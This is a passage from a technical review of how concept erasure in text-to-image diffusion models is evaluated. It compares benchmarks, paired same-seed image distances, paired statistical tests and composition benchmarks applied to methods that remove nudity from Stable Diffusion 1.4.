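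Ten pictures are too few to distinguish a score of eight from a score of six, but the drops to one or two are too large to be chance. Moon and colleagues also picked the words in this example by hand. The full test is more reliable because it uses 1,000 pictures per target, but its rule for selecting words automatically doesn't exclude synonyms of the target. A near-synonym of "nudity" should be erased along with it, so some of the low scores for unsafe content may reflect successful removal.

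### Scoring the style and the object in the same picture

UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark from 2024, combines 60 artistic styles with 20 objects. Every prompt has the form "A {object} image in {style} style", so each image is scored separately for style and object. Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* how the benchmark separates two kinds of retention. When the erased concept is a style, accuracy on other styles is *in-domain retention* and accuracy on objects is *cross-domain retention*, and the roles are reversed when the erased concept is an object.

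The benchmark comes with its own fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion and two classifiers for its styles and objects. Before any erasure, this model gets over 98% of the concepts right, so raw accuracy and the retention ratio are almost the same, and concepts the model already drew poorly can't distort the result. But the results apply to this fine-tuned model, and ordinary Stable Diffusion may respond differently to the same edit. The "in-domain" category is also broad, grouping all 59 remaining styles together however little they resemble the target.

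Lee and colleagues used the benchmark to study erasure requests that arrive one after another. They erased 12 styles in sequence and tested retention on 12 other styles and eight objects, with 40 pictures per style and 60 per object. After the first request, Concept Ablation retained both the other styles and the objects well. By the twelfth, the model could no longer produce meaningful pictures, even of objects, although it still scored well on removal. Erasing all the styles at once from the original model did much less harm.

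In-domain retention was harder to protect than cross-domain retention. Lee and colleagues tried several ways to keep the model's weights close to their original values, and these helped more with cross-domain retention than with retaining other styles. The closer a style's text embedding was to the target's, the less of that style the model retained. Testing an edit on a fresh model may underestimate the damage it would do to a model that has already been edited several times.

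### Where the benchmarks disagree

For objects and characters, the benchmark results mostly agree that UCE does the least harm to neighbors when it removes a single concept, but the results differ for art styles. The table shows how much of the original accuracy remained on the target and on its neighbors, calculated from each benchmark's scores.

| Method | Accuracy remaining on | EMMA | EraseBench | HUB |
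|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Target | 7% | 29% | 57% |
| UCE | Neighbors | 44% | 88% | 100% |
| ESD | Target | 3% | 21% | 15% |
| ESD | Neighbors | 29% | 58% | 55% |
| MACE | Target | 5% | 28% | 31% |
| MACE | Neighbors | 85% | 71% | 67% |

UCE is the best of the three at preserving neighbors on EraseBench and HUB, but MACE is far ahead on EMMA. Much of the difference in UCE's results probably comes from the edit being much stronger in EMMA's tests than in HUB's. In HUB's tests, UCE left more than half of the target style in place and did no measurable harm. In EMMA's, it removed nearly all of the style and cut the neighbors' accuracy by more than half.

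The strength of the erasure can't explain MACE's results on EMMA, where it removed the most and also preserved the most. MACE's results on styles have been erratic elsewhere too. In the tests by George and colleagues, the model could draw almost nothing after MACE erased a style. MACE's settings for styles may matter more than the choice of benchmark.

The benchmarks also differ in what they count as a neighbor of a style and how they score it. EraseBench uses other artists, scored with CLIP. EMMA uses other style categories, scored with a trained classifier. HUB uses nearby words from WordNet, scored with a vision-language model. A method could easily preserve a model's ability to generate images for words near "Van Gogh" in WordNet but lose its ability to generate Cézanne's style.

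For objects, the results of SEE and EMMA differ most. Both use the same 79 COCO objects and Stable Diffusion 1.4, but after erasure with UCE, accuracy on objects other than the target is about 67% on SEE and 93% on EMMA's random objects. For MACE, the figures are about 55% and 92%. The scorer is unlikely to explain the gap, since SEE's four scorers agree. The prompts are a better explanation. EMMA's prompts use "an image of" an object, whereas 63 of SEE's 64 prompts per object add a size, color or material. If an edit disturbs the link between attributes and objects, as the leakage test suggests, SEE's prompts would reveal damage that EMMA's simple prompts can't.

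Results also depend on which concept is erased. *Erasing with Precision* (2025) reports that many methods did badly at erasing cat, dog or frog, but all of them succeeded with tench, gas pump and golf ball. The methods were therefore hard to tell apart on those last three targets, which come from a ten-class subset of ImageNet that erasure papers often use.

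## Comparing the two models image by image at the same seed

An evaluator can also give both models the same prompt and starting noise, then measure how much the two pictures differ. This gives a separate result for every prompt, whereas FID against the original model's outputs compares two sets of images. The method works because a diffusion model's starting noise largely determines the layout of the finished picture.

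### Why the same noise gives similar pictures

Even models trained separately tend to produce the same image from the same noise. Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023), in *The Journey, Not the Destination*, call this *seed consistency*. They trained many diffusion models on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, and found that images made from the same noise were nearly indistinguishable. Two models' images were far closer in pixel distance when the noise matched than when it differed.

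They saw the same resemblance between several released versions of Stable Diffusion. Some of those versions were made by training others further, so the result is weaker evidence about separately trained models, but the versions are related much like an original model and its edited copy.

Seed consistency would also let an evaluator with a retrained reference model compare its images with the erased model's, pair by pair. Georgiev and colleagues did something similar on CIFAR-10. They removed the training images that had most influenced a picture, retrained the model, and measured how much the picture changed when they regenerated it from the same noise.

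The same researchers tested when a picture's content becomes fixed. They took a partly denoised picture of a horse, completed it many times with new noise, and counted how often a classifier still recognized a horse. Denoising ran from step 1,000 to step 0, and the share of horses rose sharply between about steps 650 and 500. Features also appeared within a short interval in Stable Diffusion 2. An edit that slightly changes the model's predictions before that interval can therefore change what the picture shows, while the same change later would only affect details.

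### Running the comparison

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, define preservation in terms of such pairs. If $G(z, c)$ is the picture a model makes from noise $z$ and prompt $c$, and $d$ is some distance between pictures, the average change is

$$D = \mathbb{E}\left[\,d\bigl(G_{\text{erased}}(z, c),\ G_{\text{original}}(z, c)\bigr)\right].$$

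To measure it, an evaluator can proceed as follows:

1. Choose prompts unrelated to the target, and keep any prompts about neighbor concepts in a separate group.
2. Generate the starting noise for each prompt once and save it. The same seed can produce different noise on different hardware, so both models should load the saved noise.
3. Use the same sampler (the program that removes the noise), number of steps, guidance scale and numerical precision for both models.
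4. Generate one picture per model for each prompt, compute the distance, and keep every distance as well as the average.

Some samplers add fresh noise at every step, so both runs need the same noise throughout. If an erasure method draws extra random numbers while it runs, its later noise will no longer match the original's, and the images will diverge for a reason unrelated to the edit. A quick check is to run the original model twice at the same seed, since the distance between the two images should be zero.

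### What each distance responds to

The simplest distance is the mean squared error between corresponding pixels, but moving an object can increase it twice as much as removing the object. Take a row of ten pixels, all black except one white one. If the white pixel disappears, one pixel is wrong and the error is 0.1. If it moves one place to the right, two pixels are wrong and the error is 0.2.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two pictures. For a window $x$ in one picture and the same window $y$ in the other,

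$$\text{SSIM}(x, y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is a window's average brightness, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance between the windows, and the constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. Identical pictures score 1. SSIM is less sensitive than pixel error to a slight change in brightness, but it still falls when edges move.

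LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares features from an image classifier instead of pixels:

$$\text{LPIPS}(x, y) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\lVert w_l \odot \bigl(\phi^l_{hw}(x) - \phi^l_{hw}(y)\bigr)\right\rVert^2.$$

The classifier's layer $l$ produces a list of features $\phi^l_{hw}$ at each position in an $H_l \times W_l$ grid. LPIPS normalizes these features, multiplies their differences by weights $w_l$, and averages over positions. A distance of zero means the pictures are identical. The weights come from people's judgments of which of two distorted image patches looked more like the undistorted one. Those judgments are relevant to blur and compression, but have little to do with whether two different pictures of a dog are equally good. LPIPS also depends on the classifier, so evaluators need to name the one they used.

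The last option is the cosine similarity between the two pictures' CLIP or DINOv2 features. Each picture gets a single list of numbers, so moving a dog across the lawn changes the result much less than replacing the dog with a cat. CLIP features mostly reflect the subject, and DINOv2 features keep more of its appearance.

*Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (Kim, Cha et al., 2026) uses a different measure for each kind of erasure. It uses SSIM for nudity, because the scene should stay the same while clothes are added, and DINOv2 for art styles, because removing a style changes the texture across the whole image. SSIM and LPIPS had a correlation of −0.98 in the nudity test, so reporting both would have added little.

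An evaluator can also leave out the part of the picture that is supposed to change. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a version of LPIPS for erased celebrities that finds the face, masks it in both pictures, and compares the rest. This works best if the face is in the same place in both pictures, because a single mask can't cover it in two different places.

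### Distances in published tests

In 2023, Gandikota and colleagues tested ESD by erasing ten artists and styles one at a time and using LPIPS to compare the edited model's pictures with the original's, both for the erased style and for others. For the five modern artists and styles, LPIPS was between 0.32 and 0.46 on the erased style and between 0.15 and 0.22 on other styles. Across all ten, the averages were 0.38 and 0.21.

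The gap varied a lot. Erasing the series "Ajin: Demi-Human" changed its own style three times as much as other styles (0.46 versus 0.15), but erasing Caravaggio changed his style only about 1.5 times as much as others (0.31 versus 0.21). *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) still reports LPIPS for both erased and unrelated styles.

*Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* gives distances after a much harsher test, in which the researchers erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 one after another. They used 1,000 ordinary captions from COCO and 100 other celebrities the model was supposed to keep. CEASE is their own method.

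| Method | LPIPS, COCO | CLIP score, COCO | LPIPS, kept celebrities | Accuracy, kept celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 26.52 | 0 | 70.6% |
| CEASE | 0.388 | 26.24 | 0.271 | 65.9% |
| Sculpting Memory | 0.429 | 25.26 | 0.597 | 0.3% |
| Concept Ablation | 0.476 | 24.26 | 0.537 | 0.0% |
| ESD | 0.540 | 21.96 | 0.544 | 12.9% |
| UCE | 0.773 | 13.15 | 0.768 | 0.0% |
| RECE | 1.002 | 16.28 | 0.972 | 0.0% |

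When the damage is this severe, LPIPS agrees fairly well with the CLIP score, with a rank correlation of 0.88 on COCO across all eight methods in the study. But methods with similar LPIPS can do very different amounts of damage. ESD and Concept Ablation have almost the same LPIPS on the celebrities the model should have kept, yet 12.9% of ESD's pictures were still recognizable, compared with none of Concept Ablation's.

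CEASE changed ordinary COCO pictures by an LPIPS distance of 0.388, about as much as ESD changed the styles it was trying to erase in the 2023 test. Its CLIP score fell by only 0.28 points. The two studies may have used different LPIPS settings, but a distance of about 0.388 probably shouldn't count as successful removal in one and serious damage in the other.

A large distance on the target is also weak evidence of good erasure, because a model that produces noise will differ from the original more than one that produces a realistic picture of someone else. On the erased celebrities, RECE had the highest LPIPS of any method, 0.974, but the FID between its pictures and the original model's was 568.

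Similarity scores, like FID against the original model's outputs, favor weak erasers. In the nudity test by Kim and colleagues, SPM had the highest SSIM, 80.69 out of 100, but a detector still found nudity in 25% of its images. Their own method, PAIR, scored 75.11 and left nudity in 2.67%. When they trained PAIR only on faulty examples, nudity rose to 11.33% and SSIM to 78.12. They therefore compare SSIM only among methods that removed nudity from at least 90% of images. These scores come from prompts likely to produce nudity, so they don't measure how much ordinary pictures changed.

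### Why a different picture may be just as good

A small change early in denoising can put a dog on the left of the picture instead of the right. Pixel error, SSIM and LPIPS will all show a large difference, even though neither picture is worse. The difference can also be small when the edited model's picture is wrong. If the original model draws a man when asked for an oboe, an edited model that draws the same man gets a distance of zero. A bird that loses a leg, or a face that turns into someone else's, may barely change the score because most of the picture is the same.

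The distance between two images doesn't show whether the change made the image better or worse. An edit that repairs a malformed hand could have the same LPIPS as one that ruins a good hand.

Gandikota and colleagues asked people to judge the direction of the change. Their 13 participants saw five real works by an artist and one further picture, then rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made it. Pictures the original model made in an artist's style averaged 3.21, compared with 2.92 after ESD had erased a different artist. The margins of error are 0.15 and 0.18, so the loss is probably real but could be very small. Safe Latent Diffusion scored 2.50, and negative prompting, which steers each picture away from a named artist during generation, scored 2.44. LPIPS had already shown that ESD changed other artists' styles. The ratings show that most of the resemblance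 to those artists survived, and that ESD preserved it better than the two alternatives.

Someone who has saved a prompt and seed for a book illustration will still notice if an update moves the main character. LPIPS measures a change that matters to that user, and the evaluator should report it as change, separately from loss of ability.

### What counts as a large distance

An LPIPS of 0.21 means little without something to compare it with. Two baselines are easy to produce from the original model:

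- **Different seeds.** Generate each prompt from two different seeds and measure the distance between the pictures. If the edited model's pictures are this far from the original's, sharing the noise no longer makes them alike.
- **A harmless change.** Generate each prompt from the same noise at two levels of numerical precision, such as 16-bit and 32-bit. The rounding errors are tiny, but they can grow over many denoising steps, so some pairs may differ visibly.

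The distance after the edit can then be placed on a scale between the two:

$$\frac{d_{\text{edit}} - d_{\text{harmless}}}{d_{\text{seeds}} - d_{\text{harmless}}}.$$

Suppose the harmless change gives an LPIPS of 0.03, different seeds give 0.73, and the edit gives 0.24. The edit has then moved the images $0.21/0.70$, or 30%, of the way from a harmless change to a new seed. Georgiev and colleagues' comparison of matching and different noise is a precedent for the first baseline, but ESD's table includes neither baseline.

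For methods that fine-tune the model, a useful third baseline is a copy of the original trained for the same number of steps on ordinary pictures, without erasing anything. If this copy's pictures differ from the original's as much as the erased model's do, the change comes from training in general and has little to do with the target.

As with the CLIP score, an average can hide a few severe changes, so the evaluator should also sort the pairs by distance and look at the most changed ones first.

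### Counting prompts won and lost

Pairs are more useful for measuring loss when the evaluator scores each picture as right or wrong. Li and colleagues define preservation with pairs but measure it by comparing the two models' average detection rates and CLIP scores, which shows the overall loss but not which prompts changed.

Suppose an evaluator runs 500 prompts, one pair each, and a VQA scorer checks every picture. The invented results are:

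| | Erased model right | Erased model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model right | 400 | 60 | 460 |
| Original model wrong | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 420 | 80 | 500 |

The edit lost 60 prompts and gained 20. Accuracy fell from 92% to 84%, a net loss of 8 points.

To find out whether chance could explain the loss, McNemar's test looks only at the 80 prompts where the models disagree. If the edit had no overall effect on accuracy, each of these would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like the toss of a coin. With $b$ losses and $c$ gains, the statistic is

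$$\frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c} = \frac{(60 - 20)^2}{80} = 20.$$

Values above 3.84 occur by chance only 5% of the time, and values of 20 or more occur less than once in 100,000 times. If fewer than about 25 prompts changed, the evaluator should calculate the coin-toss probability exactly, because the 3.84 threshold is only approximate.

The size of the loss needs an interval too. Its standard error is

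$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b - c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{80 - 3.2}}{500} \approx 1.8 \text{ points},$$

so the 95% interval runs from about 4.6 to 11.4 points.

Pairing makes this interval narrower. If the two models' results were unrelated, accuracies of 92% and 84% would produce about 74 losses and 34 gains, and the standard error would be 2.0 points. The improvement is modest here but grows as the models agree on more prompts. With 42 losses and 2 gains, the net loss is still 8 points, but the standard error falls to 1.3 points.

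Some of the 60 losses are due to chance, because the original model got those prompts right by luck and would have failed them at another seed. Comparing the original model with itself at a second seed shows how many prompts flip in each direction by chance. Rerunning the 60 lost prompts on both models with several new seeds then separates the prompts the erased model consistently fails from those it failed once by chance.

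For the same reason, an evaluator shouldn't drop the 40 prompts that the original model got wrong and report how many of the other 460 the erased model still gets right. That would make the loss $60/460$, or 13%, because it counts prompts that went from right to wrong by chance but leaves out those that went from wrong to right by chance. The retention ratio, $420/460$, gives a loss of 8.7%. An evaluator who wants only prompts the original model can handle should select them with one set of seeds and run the test with another.

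### Several pictures per prompt

Evaluators often generate several pictures per prompt, which makes McNemar's test overconfident. Suppose the 500 pairs came from 100 prompts with five seeds each. In the extreme case, the edit ruined 12 prompts at all five seeds and repaired 4 at all five. There are still 60 losses and 20 gains, but only 16 prompts changed. Counting prompts instead of pictures gives

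$$\frac{(12 - 4)^2}{16} = 4,$$

one fifth of the earlier value. The exact coin-toss calculation gives a probability of about 8%, so the evidence of a loss is now weak.

Real results fall somewhere between this case and 500 independent pairs. Resampling by prompt, a form of the bootstrap, handles all of them:

1. Draw 100 prompts at random from the 100 in the test, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will appear twice or more and others not at all.
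2. Keep all five pairs for every prompt drawn, and calculate the net loss.
3. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval for the loss.

In the extreme case, the interval runs from roughly 0 to 16 points. If the losses are spread evenly across the prompts, the interval stays close to the original 4.6 to 11.4. Resampling individual pictures would give the narrower interval in both cases.

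The same method works for continuous scores such as CLIP or VQA. For each pair of images, the evaluator subtracts the original model's score from the erased model's, averages the differences within each prompt, and resamples the prompts.

Prompts can also form groups. The celebrity test used five prompt templates for each person, and a model that can no longer generate someone's face will probably fail on all five. To estimate the loss for celebrities in general, an evaluator should resample by celebrity, keeping each person's prompts and images together.

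## Testing composition and prompt following

A model that can still draw a banana or a dog separately may fail when a prompt includes both. FID and the CLIP score barely change when a model loses this ability to compose, but GenEval and T2I-CompBench++, two benchmarks built to compare ordinary image generators, test it directly. In 2026, Komaei Koma and colleagues ran both benchmarks on erased models.

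### From one prompt to a score

Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GenEval*, wrote 553 prompts from templates. The prompts cover six tasks: one object, two objects, counting, color, position, and two objects with different colors, which they call attribute binding. The generator makes four pictures per prompt, and each picture passes or fails. For "a photo of a green banana and a brown dog", the scoring works like this:

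1. An object detector trained on COCO photographs searches the picture for a banana and a dog. If it misses either one, the picture fails.
2. The program crops the picture to each object in turn and paints the background gray.
3. CLIP compares each crop with captions such as "a photo of a green banana" and "a photo of a yellow banana", and picks the closest.
4. The picture passes only if CLIP picks green for the banana and brown for the dog.

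For the prompt "three bananas", the program counts the detector's boxes. For "a banana to the left of a dog", it compares the centers of the two boxes.

Cropping helps because CLIP tends to treat a prompt as a bag of words. When Ghosh and colleagues gave CLIP the whole picture, its scores on two-color prompts agreed with people's judgments no better than chance (a kappa of 0.01, where 1 is perfect agreement). Cropping and masking raised kappa to 0.49. Across all tasks, GenEval agreed with human annotators on 83% of pictures, compared with 88% agreement among the annotators.

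*T2I-CompBench++* (Huang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) uses eight categories, with 300 test prompts in each and ten pictures per prompt. Most of its scores give partial credit.

| Category | How the benchmark scores it |
|---|---|
| Color, shape and texture (three categories), as in "a green bench and a red car" | BLIP, a VQA model, answers one question per object, and the program multiplies the probabilities of "yes" |
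| 2D position, as in "a girl on the left of a horse" | A detector finds both objects, and the program compares the centers of their boxes |
| 3D position, as in "a girl in front of a horse" | The same detector, plus a model that estimates depth |
| Counting, as in "one pear and three knives" | Half the credit for drawing each kind of object, half for the right number |
| Actions, such as wearing or holding (the "non-spatial" category) | CLIP score |
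| Complex prompts, with more objects or mixed attributes | Average of the CLIP, BLIP and detector scores |

For the banana and the dog, BLIP answers "a green banana?" and "a brown dog?" separately. The next table uses invented probabilities to show how four pictures would score.

| Picture | Green banana? | Brown dog? | T2I-CompBench++ | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green banana, brown dog | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | Pass |
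| Yellow banana, brown dog | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.29 | Fail |
| Brown banana, green dog | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.02 | Fail |
| Green banana, no dog | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Fail |

The T2I-CompBench++ score doesn't distinguish a missing object from swapped colors. GenEval records a reason for every failure, so an evaluator can count missing objects and wrong colors separately, though published tables rarely report these counts.

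Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores low on both benchmarks even before any concept is erased. Ghosh and colleagues found that it passed 7% of the time on two-color prompts, and Huang and colleagues gave it 0.38 out of 1 for color.

### Seventeen edits to remove nudity

Komaei Koma and colleagues removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 16 methods. They tested one method, ResAlign, in two versions, so there were 17 edited models. ResAlign-u favors preserving ability, and ResAlign-s favors safety. They excluded prompts that name the target, then ran T2I-CompBench++ on all 17 models and GenEval on 12. They don't report GenEval results for attribute binding, the task that includes the banana-and-dog prompt.

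They also ran two tests of retention. In the first, ChatGPT removed the nudity from 200 nudity-related I2P prompts, for example changing "a naked man" to "a man", and BLIP scored the resulting pictures. In the second, CLIP scored pictures generated from harmless Six-CD prompts. The table's first row gives the original model's raw scores. The rows below it give changes from those scores, except for the shares of nudity removed and the FIDs.

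| Method | Nudity removed | T2I-CompBench++ | GenEval | Neutral I2P | Six-CD | COCO FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0.321 | 0.459 | 0.273 | 0.247 | 17.87 |
| UCE | 93.5% | +1.2% | −4.1% | −1.8% | −2.4% | 18.24 |
| SPM | 59.0% | +0.4% | +0.9% | −2.9% | −1.7% | 18.04 |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.0% | +1.5% | −14.7% | −4.6% | 18.34 |
| ResAlign-u | 100% | −2.8% | – | −11.4% | −5.1% | 18.49 |
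| Forget-Me-Not | 32.0% | −3.5% | −5.4% | −6.6% | −2.9% | 17.71 |
| RECE | 97.5% | −5.1% | – | −12.1% | −5.2% | 17.78 |
| ResAlign-s | 100% | −5.7% | – | −41.4% | −15.2% | 18.66 |
| Receler | 95.0% | −6.7% | −4.3% | −4.0% | −4.0% | 18.18 |
| EAP | 93.0% | −6.7% | −8.6% | −2.9% | −5.7% | 17.46 |
| SAFREE | 93.0% | −7.8% | – | −12.1% | −5.9% | 18.19 |
| ESD | 93.0% | −10.5% | −11.1% | −9.2% | −10.4% | 17.96 |
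| RACE | 84.5% | −14.9% | – | −22.4% | −11.0% | 19.10 |
| MACE | 89.5% | −16.6% | −15.9% | −36.6% | −7.8% | 18.82 |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | −36.6% | −10.2% | −64.5% | −23.4% | 18.48 |
| SalUn | 100% | −48.2% | −70.2% | −74.4% | −18.7% | 22.97 |
| Scissorhands | 100% | −63.2% | −96.5% | −80.6% | −33.9% | 49.49 |
| EraseDiff | 100% | −83.7% | −96.5% | −92.7% | −43.3% | 73.11 |

The clearest loss is in drawing two objects together. SalUn, Scissorhands and EraseDiff can no longer draw even single objects reliably. The other nine models in the GenEval test drew single objects correctly 92.5% of the time on average, the same as the original model, so a test of single objects alone would have shown no average loss. With two objects, they averaged 26.8%, compared with the original's 35.1%.

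Komaei Koma and colleagues conclude that removing the target consistently trades off against preserving composition, but their table shows a looser relationship. Six models removed nudity from every test prompt, and their T2I-CompBench++ losses ranged from 2.8% to 83.7%. ACE removed almost all nudity with no average loss, while RACE and MACE removed less and had average losses of about 15% and 17%. The most destructive methods do erase thoroughly, but thorough erasure doesn't seem to require that much damage. The removal test used ordinary prompts, so it doesn't show which of these models would withstand an attack.

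### The same models by FID

AdvUnlearn and ResAlign-u have almost identical FIDs, 18.48 and 18.49, but AdvUnlearn lost 36.6% of its T2I-CompBench++ score while ResAlign-u lost 2.8%. EAP has the best FID, better even than the original model's, yet its 2D-position score fell by 40.4%, and the number of pictures that passed GenEval's two-object test fell from 139 to 104.

Across all 17 models, the rank correlation between FID and T2I-CompBench++ is about 0.6. Most of that comes from the three collapsed models, which come last on both. Without them, the correlation is about 0.3. On the same 14 models, T2I-CompBench++ has a correlation of about 0.6 with the neutral I2P score and about 0.8 with the Six-CD CLIP score. These figures are rough with only 14 models, but they suggest that even a plain CLIP score predicts losses in composition better than FID does.

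Of those 14 models, the ones with an FID within about a point of the original model's lost anywhere from none to over a third of their compositional ability.

The Six-CD losses look small partly because CLIP scores don't fall to zero. EraseDiff, which can draw almost nothing it is asked for, still scored 0.140. If we treat 0.140 as the bottom of the scale and the original model's 0.247 as the top, AdvUnlearn's 0.189 is a little over halfway down.

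### Losses that composition tests miss

ResAlign-s lost 5.7% on T2I-CompBench++ but 41.4% on the neutral I2P prompts. The neutral prompts are nudity prompts with the nudity removed, and they often describe a person. T2I-CompBench++ prompts mostly describe objects, animals and furniture. The damage in ResAlign-s therefore seems to affect mainly concepts close to nudity, for which a general composition test has few prompts. MACE shows a smaller gap of the same kind, with losses of 16.6% on T2I-CompBench++ and 36.6% on the neutral I2P prompts.

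*SafeRedir* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the same ability differently, and the order of two methods reversed. It used prompts that still named nudity and counted how often the erased model drew a person. MACE kept the person in 90% of pictures and Receler in 61%, whereas on the neutral rewrites Receler had lost only 4.0% and MACE 36.6%.

The scorers differ, since an image of a person in the wrong setting passes a person detector but may fail BLIP's questions. The prompts probably matter too. Receler trains its erasers to act only on image regions that respond to the target's name, so they may barely change an image if the prompt omits that name, but may remove the whole figure if the prompt includes it.

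### When the original model can barely do the task

On GenEval's position task, the original model scores 0.033. UCE, Receler, AdvUnlearn and SalUn each score 0.020, listed as a 38.5% loss in the results table. The task has 100 prompts with four pictures each, so the original model got 13 of 400 pictures right and each of the four edited models got 8. These counts match the published percentage, since 5 is 38.5% of 13.

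A difference of five pictures is not enough to show a loss. Even if the models share seeds and the edit lost five correct pictures without gaining any, the coin-toss calculation for paired results gives about a 6% probability of a split that uneven by chance. Ghosh and colleagues scored unedited version 1.4 at 0.01 on this task, or about 4 pictures, and version 1.5 at 0.04, or about 16. MACE's 4 correct pictures are therefore a 69% loss from the other paper's baseline, but about the same as Ghosh and colleagues' score for unedited version 1.4.

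After erasure with SalUn, the model draws a single object correctly only a third of the time, yet its position score is the same as UCE's. The scores match because of a floor effect. The unedited model already fails almost every position prompt, so even severe damage can barely lower the score.

Position scores also depend on whether both objects appear. UCE reduced the number of correct two-object pictures from 139 to 106. If the model placed objects correctly as often as before when it drew both, that loss alone would cut the number of correct positions from 13 to about 10. The remaining drop, from 10 to 8, is not evidence that UCE made the model worse at positioning objects. Scoring position only in pictures that contain both objects would separate the ability to position objects from the ability to draw both.

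An evaluator can estimate beforehand how many pictures a test needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from $p_1$ to $p_2$, each model needs about

$$n = \frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

independent pictures. The table applies this to a relative loss of 38.5%, using GenEval scores for the original models.

| Task and model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Pictures needed |
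|---|---|---|---|
| Position, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2,600 |
| Position, SDXL | 15% | 9.2% | 500 |
| Two objects, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 35.1% | 21.6% | 170 |

GenEval's 400 pictures are more than enough to test two objects but far too few to test position on the old model. Making 26 pictures per prompt instead of four would provide the 2,600 needed, although pictures from the same prompt aren't fully independent.

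T2I-CompBench++ is better evidence of spatial damage, because the 2D-position score fell for 16 of the 17 models. The researchers don't report how many pictures they made per prompt, but if they made ten, as the benchmark's designers do, a drop like UCE's from 0.117 to 0.092 would be hard to attribute to chance. Missing objects could also explain part of this drop.

### Scores that rise after erasure

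Eleven of the 17 edited models scored higher than the original on shape, with gains of up to 18.5%. Removing nudity is unlikely to make a model better at drawing round clocks or long benches, so the original's score may be too low. Komaei Koma and colleagues measured 0.326 for the unedited model, while Huang and colleagues measured 0.358 for the same model. Against the higher figure, only four of the eleven would show a gain.

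Of the three attribute scorers, the one for shape is also the least reliable. BLIP's agreement with human ratings was 0.63 for color, 0.52 for texture and 0.27 for shape, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. A change in how edited pictures look could raise the shape score without making the shapes more accurate.

UCE's overall gain of 1.2% depends on the shape category, without which its average falls by 1.0%. Neither figure shows the 21.6% drop in 2D position. UCE's near-perfect average is a reasonable sign that most of the model's abilities survived, but on GenEval the model produced almost a quarter fewer correct two-object pictures than before.

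Small gains on GenEval need the same caution. Overall scores vary between sets of seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.01, and ACE and SPM beat the original model by only 0.007 and 0.004.

Erasure appears to damage the action category least, with an average loss of 6.6%. But this category is scored with CLIP, and EraseDiff kept 64% of its score there while failing almost everything else. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4V, a vision-language model, matched human ratings of this category much better than CLIP did (0.48 compared with 0.25). The small loss may reflect CLIP's narrow range more than the models' ability to draw people holding or wearing things, and rescoring the pictures with GPT-4V would help check this.

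### Why AdvUnlearn does better on GenEval

AdvUnlearn lost 36.6% on one benchmark and 10.2% on the other. The separate tasks explain most of the gap.

| Task | Benchmark | AdvUnlearn's change |
|---|---|---|
| One object | GenEval | +0.7% |
| Counting one kind of object | GenEval | −7.8% |
| Color of one object | GenEval | −8.3% |
| Two objects | GenEval | −43.2% |
| Counting, mostly with several kinds of object | T2I-CompBench++ | −49.8% |
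| Colors of two objects | T2I-CompBench++ | −52.0% |

The model still draws one kind of object well but fails when a prompt names several kinds. Komaei Koma and colleagues noticed that it often left out the first object mentioned. GenEval's average adds up raw scores, and the easiest tasks, single objects and colors, make up 71% of the original model's total, so a large loss on two-object prompts barely changes the average. The missing attribute-binding task would have added another set of two-object prompts.

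SalUn shows the opposite pattern, with a larger loss on GenEval, because it also fails the single-object tasks. Both averages are valid, but they depend on a mix of easy and hard prompts chosen for comparing unedited generators, so the separate task scores are more useful for an erased model.

### One target on one old model

UCE did better in this study than almost any other method. In SEE's tests, where the targets were everyday objects, UCE lowered accuracy on everything else from 92% to 67%. The difference in targets probably explains much of the gap, because UCE's side effects grow with a word's overlap with the target, and "nudity" overlaps less with "banana" and "dog" than "couch" does with "chair". SEE's more detailed prompts may also contribute.

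GenEval's objects come from the same COCO list that SEE uses for erasure. Running GenEval, minus the prompts that mention couches, on a model with "couch" erased would show whether object erasure harms composition more than nudity removal does.

The study also tests only one edit per configuration, so it can't separate a method's typical effect from the effect of a single run's settings. MACE's FID is 18.82 here, but Chen and colleagues measured 51.24 when they used it to remove unsafe content. The ranking depends too heavily on setup to guide the choice of a method for another target.

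Stable Diffusion 1.4 is weak at composition even before a concept is erased. Erasure could harm composition more in stronger generators, because they have more compositional ability to lose, or less, because they may have learned to attach attributes to objects more robustly.

### Scorers that fall behind the generators

GenEval no longer suits newer generators. For *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected over 23,000 human judgments of pictures that eight generators made from GenEval prompts, and compared the judgments with the automatic scores. They also wrote a harder set of 800 prompts, each combining three to ten elements such as objects, colors, materials, numbers and relations. People judged pictures for about half of these prompts. The table gives results for five of the eight generators, using the prompts in their original wording.

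| Generator | GenEval, automatic score | GenEval, human score | GenEval 2, elements correct | GenEval 2, whole prompt correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
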